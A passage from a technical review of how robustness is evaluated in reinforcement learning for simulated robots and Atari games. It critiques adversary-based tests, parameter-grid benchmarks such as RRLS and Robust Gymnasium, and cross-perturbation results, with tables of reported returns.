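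Dong and colleagues call this test the "worst adversary", but a return reported with a ± is presumably an average over seeds, not the lowest return found. The population policy on HalfCheetah has a mean of 0.24 and a deviation of 0.36, so its lowest return was probably far below 0.24. Dong and colleagues also don't say separately how long the test adversaries trained.

Repeating the experiments with PPO changed the ranking. On Hopper, the herd policy lost its large advantage, scoring 0.87 against a new adversary compared with 0.88 for the one-adversary policy. It kept its lead on the other two robots, scoring 0.51 compared with the population's 0.28 on HalfCheetah, and 0.71 compared with 0.53 on Walker2d. Since PPO presumably trained the test adversaries as well, it is unclear whether the Hopper policies had become more robust or the attacks weaker. Attacking every policy with both algorithms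 and keeping the lower score would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

### Cross-tests with the herd's own adversaries

Dong and colleagues also trained a variant on Hopper that updates all ten adversaries in each round instead of the worst three. They tested every method against the worst adversary from each version's herd, which is a swap test with hand-picked opponents. The variant could not withstand the worst adversary from its own herd.

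This is the opposite of the usual pattern, in which a policy scores best against the adversary it trained with. It suggests that training stopped before the policy had learned to handle all its opponents. The main test may also have a gap. The same variant scored 0.63 there against newly trained adversaries, and if its return against its own herd was well below that, the new search failed to find an attack that already existed. An evaluator can guard against this with little extra computation by adding the adversaries left over from training, across all methods, to the pool of attackers before taking the minimum.

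### A baseline that nobody attacked

In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. Their training method discourages the adversary from pushing a robot that is already close to falling, on the grounds that the robot learns little from an inevitable fall. After training, they froze each policy, optimised an adversary further against it, and averaged the results over five seeds. Their method had the highest mean return on all four tasks.

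The margins are small next to the variation between seeds. On Walker-Run, the new method scored 300 and its best adversarially trained rival 258, a lead of 42 with a standard error of about 31. On Hopper-Stand the lead is 37 with a standard error of 99, and on Cheetah-Run it is 17 with a standard error of 22. On Cartpole-Balance, the two best methods both score about 498 and differ by a quarter of a point. Wu and colleagues also say their method has low sensitivity to initialisation, but on Hopper-Stand its standard deviation, 191, is as large as its mean.

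The comparison also lacks its most useful row, plain SAC under attack. Wu and colleagues report only SAC's undisturbed return because, they explain, it has no adversarial agent. But an evaluator can train an adversary against any frozen policy, as Dong and colleagues did with their own baseline. Without SAC's score under attack, readers cannot tell from the table how much robustness any of the adversarial methods added. On Walker-Run, the 2017 method scored 258 under attack, and SAC scored 261 undisturbed. The 2017 method may resist the attack well, or the attack may be so weak that SAC would have survived it too.

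### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge can mean what the adversary observes while the robot is moving, or what the evaluator may use to train the adversary, such as the policy's weights. If the policy randomises, an adversary that sees the chosen action before it pushes can use disturbances that depend on that action, so the true worst-case performance may be lower than against an adversary that doesn't see it. Extra information during training doesn't change which disturbances are permitted, but it may bring the search closer to the worst of them.

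Gleave and colleagues used a black-box attacker, which had no access to the policy's weights. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a white-box attacker, which can compute how each observed number influences the policy's network. It corrupts the robot's sensor readings within a fixed limit, using a learned mask to identify the readings that matter most, such as particular joint angles, and concentrate the changes there.

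Zhang and colleagues argue that access to a policy's weights does not guarantee an effective attack. Earlier white-box attacks, borrowed from image classification, look for the change that most alters the policy's next action. A robot may recover from one odd action, so the loss of return can be small. They train their attacker by reinforcement learning to lower the return over the whole episode, with the frozen policy as part of its environment. They report larger losses of reward and speed, and more falls, than with earlier attacks.

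An evaluator usually owns the policy, so there is little reason to withhold its weights from a test, even though real disturbances are not chosen using them. An attacker can use the network's gradients to calculate how a false sensor reading changes the action. These gradients are not enough for attacks that apply forces, because calculating how a push moves the leg would also require gradients of the simulator or a learned model of it.

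### Thousands of attackers

The largest search among these studies also concerns corrupted observations. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained 2,328 attackers for each combination of method and robot, using three families of attack with hundreds of settings each. Earlier studies they cite used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. The full search took about 1,382 CPU-hours per combination, or about 33,000 for all eight methods on three robots.

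Which method scored higher depended on the type of attack. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial, one of the new methods, scored 4,681 against the Robust SARSA attack, slightly more than the 4,614 of Radial + SA, an existing combination. Against the SA-RL attack, RaC-Radial scored 3,728 and Radial + SA scored 4,620.

Robust SARSA produced the lowest return in 13 of the 24 combinations, with 432 attackers and 172 of the 1,382 hours. PA-AD had the largest budget, with 1,296 attackers and 935 hours, but produced the lowest return in only 3. A training budget is worth reporting, but it is a poor guide to an attack's strength unless the attacks being compared use the same algorithm.

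Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic. Andam and colleagues ran the full search on several candidate policies per method and reported the one that did best under attack, so they used the same attackers to choose the policy and to score it. Each score is also an interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of episodes. RaC-Radial's lowest score on Walker2d is 4,644, with a standard deviation of 1,333, so some of the discarded episodes were probably much worse.

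### How strong the attack may be

These comparisons all hold the bound fixed, and a different bound can change their results. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue that the right attack strength varies even within an episode. In their example, an agent can lose nearly all its observations on open ground and still recover, but the same loss on a narrow bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however good the policy.

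Their solution for training is to limit an attack by what it leaves achievable. Let $V_0$ be the best return that any policy could earn without an attack, and $V_{\text{worst}}$ the best that any policy could earn under the strongest permitted one. An attack $\nu$ qualifies if the best achievable return against it satisfies

$$V_\nu \;\ge\; V_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(V_0 - V_{\text{worst}})$$

for a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Schott and colleagues require this for every state and action, not only for the episode as a whole. With $V_0=3{,}500$, $V_{\text{worst}}=500$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the attack must leave at least 2,000 within reach. They report that intermediate values of $\alpha$ improved robustness over a range of attack strengths and preserved undisturbed performance, compared with training at fixed or random strengths.

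The same idea helps to interpret a retrained adversary. If two policies both fall to a return of 500 under a bound at which no policy could earn more, the bound was too high to tell them apart. If another policy could still earn 3,000, both have failed badly. Nobody can compute the best achievable return for a walking robot exactly, but a policy trained against the new adversary estimates it from below, much as the masked runner showed that You Shall Not Pass was still winnable. Repeating the attack at several bounds would also show the strength at which each policy begins to fail.

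## The 2024 Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite: worst and average scores on a parameter grid

An evaluator can look for a policy's worst case under changed physics without training an adversary, by running the frozen policy at every combination of robot masses and friction on a grid. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), which Zouitine and colleagues released in June 2024, standardizes this test on six MuJoCo tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, InvertedPendulum and HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid has to get up from the floor.

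### The parameter sets

Each task has sets of one, two and three varying parameters, except InvertedPendulum, which stops at two (pole mass from 1 to 31 and cart mass from 1 to 11). On Hopper, for example, the smallest set varies only friction, the next adds the mass of the torso, and the largest adds the mass of the thigh. These are the three-parameter sets, with the default values in brackets:

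| Task | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (0.33) | front left leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.04) | front right leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.06) |
| HalfCheetah | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.4) | torso mass 0.1–7.0 (6.36) | back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 (1.53) |
| Hopper | friction 0.1–3.0 (1.0) | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
| HumanoidStandup | torso mass 0.1–16.0 (8.32) | right foot mass 0.1–5.0 (1.77) | left thigh mass 0.1–8.0 (4.53) |
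| Walker | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.7) | torso mass 0.1–5.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |

Some of these ranges are extreme. Ant's front left leg can weigh 75 times as much as usual. Hopper's torso is always lighter than the default, so the set doesn't include the standard robot.

RRLS also includes sets of forces modelled on the 2017 study, with each force component between −3 and 3. On Hopper the force acts on the foot, as it did in 2017. Other environments match the study less closely. On Ant, for example, the forces act on the torso and front legs, whereas Pinto and colleagues applied them to all four feet. Stating a bound is an improvement on the 2017 paper, which gave none. The grid scores below come from the parameter sets, not from these forces.

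### From a grid to a score

The parameter sets and scoring come from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022). Each parameter takes ten evenly spaced values, so a three-parameter set gives a grid of 1,000 cells. In RRLS, every policy runs five episodes in each cell, and its worst-case score is the lowest of the 1,000 cell means. Zouitine and colleagues trained ten policies per method from different seeds and averaged their scores.

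Returns differ hugely between tasks, from hundreds on Hopper to about 100,000 on HumanoidStandup, so nobody can average them directly. RRLS first rescales a method's score $v$ on each task:

$$\tilde v = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\rvert}$$

TD3, which here means ordinary training on the default robot, always has a normalized score of 0. M2TD3, the max-min method of Tanabe and colleagues, has a normalized score of 1 wherever it beats TD3. On Hopper, for example, the worst-case scores of TD3 and M2TD3 are 69 and 274, so domain randomization's 245 becomes 0.86.

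A return of 245 on Hopper means the robot falls almost at once, despite the rescaled score of 0.86. That score measures progress relative to M2TD3, which itself fails in Hopper's lowest cell.

### The results

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on the three-parameter sets, all built on TD3 and trained for five million steps. Besides TD3, domain randomization and M2TD3, they included RARL, the alternating scheme of 2017, and NR-MDP, the blending adversary of Tessler and colleagues. The worst-case returns, with standard deviations over the ten seeds, are:

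| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 ± 824 | −546 ± 159 | 69 ± 43 | 64,577 ± 16,607 | 114 ± 211 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 20 ± 395 | 2,211 ± 916 | 245 ± 167 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 1,318 ± 778 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 ± 649 | 2,032 ± 410 | 274 ± 132 | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 960 ± 744 | −212 ± 219 | 170 ± 46 | 67,822 ± 21,555 | 360 ± 186 | 0.33 |
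| NR-MDP | −745 ± 485 | −819 ± 63 | 6 ± 9 | 48,318 ± 11,093 | 16 ± 4 | −0.58 |

The average returns over the same cells are:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,600 ± 1,469 | 2,351 ± 357 | 733 ± 382 | 100,533 ± 12,298 | 2,965 ± 685 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 7,501 ± 143 | 6,170 ± 443 | 1,688 ± 226 | 110,940 ± 22,396 | 4,611 ± 463 | 1.68 |
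| M2TD3 | 5,577 ± 317 | 4,001 ± 315 | 1,193 ± 255 | 109,598 ± 12,992 | 4,311 ± 878 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 4,651 ± 395 | 207 ± 887 | 276 ± 52 | 104,765 ± 17,401 | 2,493 ± 1,114 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | 4,198 ± 91 | 1,389 ± 283 | 340 ± 4 | 92,972 ± 2,251 | 1,501 ± 454 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 scores highest in the worst case, and domain randomization scores highest on average. RARL is ahead of plain TD3 in the worst case but behind it on average. The reversal between M2TD3 and domain randomization is sharpest on Ant, where domain randomization has the best average of the five methods, 7,501, but scores 20 in its worst grid cell.

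M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomization is less general than the last column suggests. The lead is clear on Ant, at 2,303 points with a standard error of about 240, but on Walker it is 896 with a standard error of 487. The differences on Hopper and HumanoidStandup are well within the noise, and domain randomization is slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. HumanoidStandup still accounts for 40% of M2TD3's lead in the mean rescaled score. Rescaling divides by the gap between TD3 and M2TD3, which is only 7,324 points on that task, so a noisy difference becomes almost a full unit. Domain randomization has a clearly higher average score than M2TD3 on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

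### Who trained on the grid

The methods that did best were trained on the same parameter ranges that the grid tests. Domain randomization drew its training parameters from those ranges, and M2TD3 searched them for harmful settings. RARL probably trained on them too. A companion paper, *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), reports the same RARL scores and describes an adversary that sets physical parameters, whereas the 2017 version's adversary pushed the robot. Only TD3 and NR-MDP had not been trained with changed masses and friction.

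The average over the grid is close to what domain randomization maximises in training, and the minimum is close to what M2TD3 maximises. Each method scored best on its own objective. That is informative because training often fails to achieve its objective, but neither result measures how the policies would handle a perturbation outside the set.

The test is harder for NR-MDP, and its worst score on the grid was lower than plain TD3's on every task. Its average was also lower on every task except Ant. The 2019 study reported that the same kind of adversary helped with unseen masses. The results may differ because the RRLS ranges are much wider, or because of the adversary's weight, which Zouitine and colleagues do not list among their training settings.

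However, NR-MDP earned about 10,990 on HalfCheetah and 3,140 on Hopper against the adversary it had trained with, compared with averages of 1,389 and 340 across the parameter grid. Someone who looked only at returns against the training adversary would have picked it as the best policy for HalfCheetah.

### How M2TD3 looks for the worst case

M2TD3 keeps the parameters fixed during an episode, as domain randomization does, but chooses them to lower the policy's return. Its critic takes the parameters as an input along with the state and action, so it can estimate the return for any parameters in the set. The algorithm keeps five candidate settings. At each update, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated return, shifts it in the direction that lowers the estimate further, and improves the policy against it. It replaces a candidate with a random one if the candidate is too close to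 another or rarely has the lowest estimate. After an initial random phase, new episodes use parameters drawn from around the candidates.

Domain randomization is therefore roughly a random-disturbance baseline for M2TD3. Both vary the same parameters, but only M2TD3 searches for values that make the policy perform badly. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that search, because domain randomization's critic does not take the parameters as input. Testing a version whose critic does would show how much of M2TD3's advantage comes from the search.

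In 2022, Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomization on 19 parameter sets, with 30 episodes per cell. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case score on 13 sets, and domain randomization had the higher average on 13. The three-parameter Ant set is the only one on which M2TD3's worst-case lead in RRLS is beyond doubt. That lead was 2,303 points in RRLS but 420 in the 2022 study. Both methods' averages on this set were also about half as high in 2022, so the two studies may have used different versions of the robot.

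Their most instructive result concerns the width of the range. They tested Hopper with two ranges of friction and got these worst-case returns:

| Friction range | TD3 on the default robot | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.0 | 2,840 | 3,420 | 2,880 |
| 0.1 to 3.0 | 400 | 528 | 621 |

On the narrower range, domain randomization scored highest and M2TD3 did no better than TD3, which had trained without any change in friction. Tanabe and colleagues suspect that max-min training is harder to get right, so a method that optimises the average can win when returns vary little over the set. Raising the upper limit from 2.0 to 3.0 lowered TD3's worst-case score by about 2,400 points. TD3 trained on neither range, so its drop comes entirely from the added friction values. The other two methods trained on whichever range they were tested on, but M2TD3 still lost about 2,260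 points, and domain randomization lost about 2,890, more than TD3. A worst-case score therefore means little without the limits of its range. M2TD3 also scored higher than domain randomization on the wider range, though domain randomization's standard error of 255 makes that order uncertain.

### Parameters that change during an episode

At each grid point, a robot keeps the same mass and friction for the whole episode. This suits differences between robots from one factory, or wear too slow to matter within a single run. Many robust methods instead assume an adversary that may choose new parameters at every time step. A pendulum's pole could then be light at one step and heavy at the next, which no real pole can do, and a policy trained to handle such changes may become needlessly cautious.

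Let $\Xi$ be the parameter set and $T$ the number of steps. An adversary that can change the parameters can also leave them alone, so for any frozen policy

$$\min_{\xi_{1},\dots,\xi_{T}\in\Xi} J(\pi;\,\xi_{1},\dots,\xi_{T}) \;\le\; \min_{\xi\in\Xi} J(\pi;\,\xi)$$

where the left side is the return under the worst sequence of parameters and the right side the return under the worst fixed setting. A learned adversary may come nowhere near the left side. RARL earned 1,040 on Hopper against its own adversary but only 276 on average over the grid. If that adversary could choose any parameters in the set, it would have done far more damage by picking one bad cell and staying there.

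The two assumptions also produce different policies. Tanabe and colleagues compared M3DDPG with a version of their own method that uses the same base algorithm, DDPG. M3DDPG trains its critic as if the parameters could take their worst values again at each step, while their version keeps the parameters fixed. On tests with fixed parameters, their version had the higher worst-case score on 17 of the 19 sets. They attribute the difference to M3DDPG being too cautious.

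In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine and colleagues tested policies both on a parameter grid and against an adversary that changes the parameters during an episode. They rescaled every parameter to the range 0 to 1 and let the adversary shift the parameters by at most 0.001 per step, so moving one across its full range takes an entire 1,000-step episode. They trained this adversary for five million steps against each frozen policy. Domain randomization had a higher rescaled score than M2TD3 against the adversary (1.47 to 1.00), but a lower one on the lowest-scoring grid cell (0.52 to 1.00).

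This looks as if slowly changing parameters suit domain randomization better than fixed ones. The unscaled returns suggest a simpler explanation:

| Task | Domain randomization: lowest cell | Grid average | Slow adversary | M2TD3: lowest cell | Grid average | Slow adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20 | 7,501 | 7,247 | 2,323 | 5,577 | 5,622 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,211 | 6,170 | 4,986 | 2,032 | 4,001 | 3,671 |
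| Hopper | 245 | 1,688 | 1,642 | 274 | 1,193 | 1,120 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,887 | 110,940 | 109,618 | 71,901 | 109,598 | 102,839 |
| Walker | 1,318 | 4,611 | 4,380 | 2,214 | 4,311 | 4,078 |

Returns against the slow adversary are close to the grid averages and far above the lowest cells. In the same paper's tests with scripted changes, the parameters start at a random point in the set. If they did so here as well, the adversary spent much of each episode on the way to the harmful region, and its "worst case" was mostly an average over starting points. Zouitine and colleagues argue that their adversaries had converged, because the policies' returns dropped quickly and then levelled off. That rules out an obviously unfinished search, but a test that started the parameters in each policy's lowest cell would be much harder to pass. (The rescaled scores also don't follow exactly from these returns: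 M2TD3 is below TD3's 104,877 on HumanoidStandup, yet its rescaled score there is 1.)

Training against the slow adversary seems to work well. A variant of M2TD3 trained this way matched the original on the lowest grid cell, with a mean rescaled score of 1.02, and had a far higher grid average, 2.91 against 1.00. But the lowest-cell scores differed greatly on individual tasks, falling from M2TD3's 2,323 to −271 on Ant and rising from 2,032 to 3,287 on HalfCheetah.

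### Noise in the lowest cell

The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, and the error grows with the number of cells. Suppose 100 cells all have a true mean return of 3,000, and each estimate has a standard error of 100. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate is on average 2.51 standard errors below the true mean, so the reported worst case is about 2,750 even though all the cells are equally good. With 1,000 cells, the lowest estimate is on average 3.24 standard errors below the mean, or about 2,680. Running 30 episodes per cell instead of five would cut the standard error to 41 and raise the lowest of the 1,000 estimates to about 2,870.

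This bias is larger for the policy with more variable scores, so comparing two policies does not cancel it. If one policy has a true score of 3,000 in all 1,000 cells, measured with a standard error of 100, and a steadier policy has a true score of 2,800 in every cell, with a standard error of 20, their lowest measured scores would be about 2,680 and 2,740. The steadier policy would rank higher even though its true minimum is 200 lower.

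The problem is worse for legged robots, because a robot that falls loses most of the episode's return. If a robot scores 3,300 when it stays up and 200 when it falls, and it falls in a tenth of its episodes whatever the parameters, its true mean is 2,990 in every cell. With five episodes per cell, about nine of the 1,000 cells will contain three or more falls, and the lowest cell average will almost certainly be 1,440 or less.

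Domain randomization's worst score of 20 on Ant is probably not due to chance. For one cell to show five failures out of five by luck alone, a policy would have to fail in about a quarter of its episodes across the whole grid, and a policy that failed that often would be unlikely to have the best average of the five methods. Chance could more easily explain smaller gaps between an average and a minimum.

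The remedy, which takes few extra episodes, is to use the grid only to find the lowest cell, run fresh episodes there, and report the new mean. In the example with 100 equal cells, the expected result is then 3,000, the correct value. When the cells differ, the retested cell may not be the true lowest, so the new figure can be somewhat too high. Retesting the ten lowest cells with 100 episodes each makes this less likely and takes 1,000 episodes, a fifth of what the five-episode grid required. Choosing the lowest of those ten introduces a small bias, which a final set of fresh episodes in that cell removes.

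### Failures between the grid points

Repeating the tests cannot find a failure that lies between grid points, and missing such failures makes a policy look better than it is. If the ten values include both ends of the range, the two lightest front left legs on the Ant grid weigh 0.01 and 0.34. The default, 0.04, lies between them, as do weights up to eight times the default. A policy could fail at every weight from 0.05 to 0.30 without lowering its score, even though these are among the most likely errors in a model of the real robot.

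A grid is more likely to miss a failure when more parameters vary. Suppose a policy fails in a box-shaped region located at random inside the range and half a grid step wide in each parameter. A grid point falls in that region half the time with one parameter, but only one time in eight with three. Halving the grid step ensures that a point falls in any region of this size, but with three parameters it takes about eight times as many episodes.

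Testing only the extreme values of a parameter can miss the worst score. When Tanabe and colleagues tracked M2TD3 during training on HalfCheetah with friction from 0.1 to 4.0, the friction value with the lowest return shifted back and forth among 0.1, 4.0 and 0.5, which is close to the default of 0.4.

Extra episodes are better used to test random settings near the lowest-scoring cells and near the default robot, and then to retest, with fresh episodes, any setting that produces a new lowest score.

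## Robust Gymnasium and perturbations of a kind absent from training

The parameter grids of RRLS change a robot's masses and friction, but the policy still receives exact sensor values and the motors execute its commands exactly. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark that can also disturb the sensor values and the commands. It contains over 60 tasks in eleven groups, including MuJoCo walkers, robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and teams of agents that share one body. Some tasks support only some of the perturbations.

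| Where it acts | What changes | Example from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the state that the policy reads | Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 on HalfCheetah |
| Action | the command on its way to the motors | the same noise levels on HalfCheetah |
| Reward | the feedback that the learner receives | Gaussian noise on HalfCheetah |
| Environment | the robot's body or its surroundings | on Ant, gravity between normal and about twice normal, with varying wind |

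Reward noise can only affect training, because a frozen policy does not use its reward. So in one of their reward experiments, Gu and colleagues trained with noisy rewards and tested without any noise.

The perturbations can be random or adversarial, and they can act at every step or only occasionally. Changes to the environment can also be fixed shifts, such as a longer torso, or outside interference, such as a second robot arm blocking the way. For the adversarial mode, users can plug in any attack algorithm. Gu and colleagues demonstrate it with a large language model, which receives the robot's state, the current and previous reward and a permitted noise range, and returns a slightly altered state as the policy's input. On Ant, this lowered PPO's return more than uniform noise from the same range did, and attacking every 100 steps lowered it more than attacking every 500.

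That is weak evidence about the worst case, because nobody trained the language model to lower the return, and its prompt even specifies noise that will "improve the learning algorithm's robustness". The random comparison is also unusual because its values lie between 0.2 and 0.8. They shift every reading upwards by 0.5 on average, which amounts to a sensor bias plus some noise.

### Few robust methods face a new kind of perturbation

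Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing, with the perturbation present either during both training and testing or only at test time. They ran plain PPO on HalfCheetah both ways, and its return fell faster as the noise increased when training had not included the noise.

Gu and colleagues tested the robust methods only with disturbances present during training. The closest they came to a cross-test was an experiment with ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that corrupts its observations. They compared ATLA with RSC, a method designed for misleading correlations, on a door-opening task in which the door's distance and handle height vary together, and on a lifting task in which an object's position and colour vary together. RSC's reward was steadier than ATLA's. But both methods were trained under these changes, so the experiment measures how well they learn under them,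 not how well they transfer. Most of the results are learning curves over three to five seeds, and hardly any returns are given as numbers.

Robust Gymnasium can be used to train a policy under one kind of perturbation and test it under another, but its published experiments with robust methods do not include such tests. These tests are rare in the literature generally.

### Why robustness to forces need not cover the sensors

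A force adversary never corrupts sensor readings, so a policy trained against it can rely on them completely without being penalised during training.

The earlier example of a point on a line shows how this can lead to the wrong choice. The next position is $x' = x + u + w$. Policy B cancels the whole measured error with $u=-x$, and policy C cancels only half of it with $u=-x/2$. Against a force between −1 and 1, B keeps the point within 1 of zero after every step, while under C a steady push can drive it almost to 2. Training against forces would therefore select B.

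Now remove the force and let the sensor report $x+e$, where $e$ is fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The next positions are

$$x'_B = -e, \qquad x'_C = \tfrac{1}{2}x - \tfrac{1}{2}e$$

B's position has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. C's variance $v$ settles where $v = v/4 + \sigma^2/4$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58\,\sigma$. C is now clearly better, because it reacts less to each false reading and averages over several of them. (If the sensor error is constant, both policies settle equally far from zero, so the time pattern of an error matters as well as its location.)

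*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) describes a perturbed state as a special case of perturbed transitions, which is a formal objection to treating the two as different kinds. In the toy case, a sensor error $e$ does have exactly the effect of a force $-e$ on B, but on C it acts like a force of only $-e/2$. A force adversary pushes both policies equally hard, so C gains nothing from its weaker response to bad readings. The paper is right that one framework can contain both perturbations, but a policy benefits only if its training set includes disturbances that grow with its own reaction.

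Adversaries that act through the motors have a similar gap, since they cannot reproduce every change of mass or friction.

### Cross-tests on control tasks

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues came close to the comparison that is needed in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022). They tested two adversarial methods that use different channels in training. RARL (2017) trained against a force on the body, and the 2020 population method trained against disturbances to the action. They tested both on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated quadrotor, with disturbances to observations, actions and forces.

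Each method helped mainly against the kind of disturbance it was trained on. On the cart-pole, RARL did slightly better than plain PPO under larger random forces on the pole, and about the same under observation noise and changed pole lengths. The population method did best under random action noise. On the quadrotor, each method also beat PPO against its own kind of disturbance. Glossop and colleagues suggest that this may reflect "limited generalisability", or that policies should be trained against a mixture of disturbances.

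Even against the kind of disturbance it was trained on, an adversarial method's advantage depended on the disturbance's shape over time. Of four methods, RARL was marginally the best under a sudden, lasting force on the pole, and PPO under a brief one. Under a brief disturbance to the action, the population method failed at lower strengths than the other three, so describing it as robust to action disturbances in general would have been too broad.

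Training with randomized physical parameters transferred much better. Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO with domain randomization over pole length, pole mass and cart mass, using three range widths. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the cart-pole, where lower is better.

| Test | Plain PPO | Narrow range | Medium range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default cart-pole | 0.179 | 0.148 | 0.160 | 0.276 |
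| Parameters × 1.5 | 17.272 | 11.379 | 0.325 | 0.181 |
| Parameters × 8 | 6.876 | 6.133 | 5.058 | 3.638 |
| Observation and action noise | 2.531 | 0.501 | 0.629 | 0.347 |
| Force on the pole | 20.582 | 9.987 | 2.349 | 1.511 |

No policy in the table was trained on the kinds of perturbation in the last two rows. Compared with plain PPO, the widest randomization cut the error under forces by 93% and the error under noise by 86%, but increased the error on the default system by 54%. The result for forces is convincing because plain PPO's error of 20.582 has a spread of only 7.703. For noise, PPO's spread of 5.961 is more than twice its mean, so a few bad runs may explain much of the difference.

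The robustness may transfer because a policy that must balance many different poles has to keep a wider safety margin, which also helps against pushes. But domain randomization did not keep this advantage on the quadrotor, where it was clearly ahead only for unusually light drones. The policy had stopped improving early in training, and Glossop and colleagues suspect that the randomization range was badly chosen.

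Training on a perturbation does not guarantee robustness to it either. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and the population method with various levels of white noise on the cart-pole. Training without noise almost always gave the better policy, even for noisy tests. When training included observation noise, the return fell almost to zero. Training PPO for up to twice as long did not fix the problem for noisy forces.

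The 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues is the newest cross-test on control tasks. In its tests of individual perturbations, which cover 44 configurations, domain randomization did best among the online methods under delayed commands as well as changed physics. ATLA-SA-PPO, a version of ATLA trained on perturbed observations, also did best under perturbed actions.

ATLA-SA-PPO differs from plain PPO in more than its adversary, so its results don't by themselves show that training against perturbed observations also protects against perturbed actions. It also has a memory of past observations and a penalty that discourages large reactions to small changes in the input, and either could help with imprecise motors. As with policy C, the benefit may come from smaller reactions, however they were produced. Testing a version with the memory and the penalty but no adversary would show how much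 the adversary contributes.

The transfer also had limits. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA-PPO and the strongest method trained on recorded data on Hopper with a combination of changed physics, weaker actuation, outside forces and delays. Delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds, changed physics cut it by even more, and the combination was worse than any single perturbation. Similarly, in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025), a policy also trained on recorded data stayed robust to an attack that picks harmful next states within a small range, but coped less well with changes in body shape. The paper attributes this to the absence of such changes from the training data.

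### Korkmaz's image changes

In the control tests, training against one kind of perturbation mostly did little to help against other kinds, and it may also do harm. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, AAAI 2023) compared three policies that play Atari games from screen images. One had ordinary training, and the other two used SA-DDQN and RADIAL, methods that add a penalty during training so that small, deliberately chosen pixel changes do not alter the policy's decisions.

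Korkmaz then changed the images in ways that did not depend on the policy: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artifacts, slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, and a small change of perspective. The measure is the share of the score that a change destroys,

$$I = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{minimum}}}$$

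so 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse.

The main result comes from varying the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel had a negligible effect on the plainly trained policy but an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained one. Korkmaz reports that the plainly trained policy was also more robust over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression artifacts.

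At fixed strengths, the results for the games BankHeist and Pong look quite different:

| Image change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Plain | Pong: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
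| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly every policy collapses. The largest exception is the adversarially trained SA-DDQN in BankHeist, where blur had almost no effect on it but cut the plain policy's score by 98%. Korkmaz took these settings from an earlier experiment in which they had already ruined the plain policy's score, so that policy had almost no room to do better than the others. The sweeps include milder changes and are better evidence for Korkmaz's claim, but the blur result shows that the claim does not hold for every image change.

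Korkmaz explains the weakness by spatial frequency. The deliberate attacks mostly add fine detail to the image, whereas a change of brightness alters its broad, slowly varying parts, and training against the attacks may make a policy more sensitive to brightness changes. SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, which affects fine detail, fits this explanation. Its collapse under compression artifacts fits less well, because they also affect fine detail.

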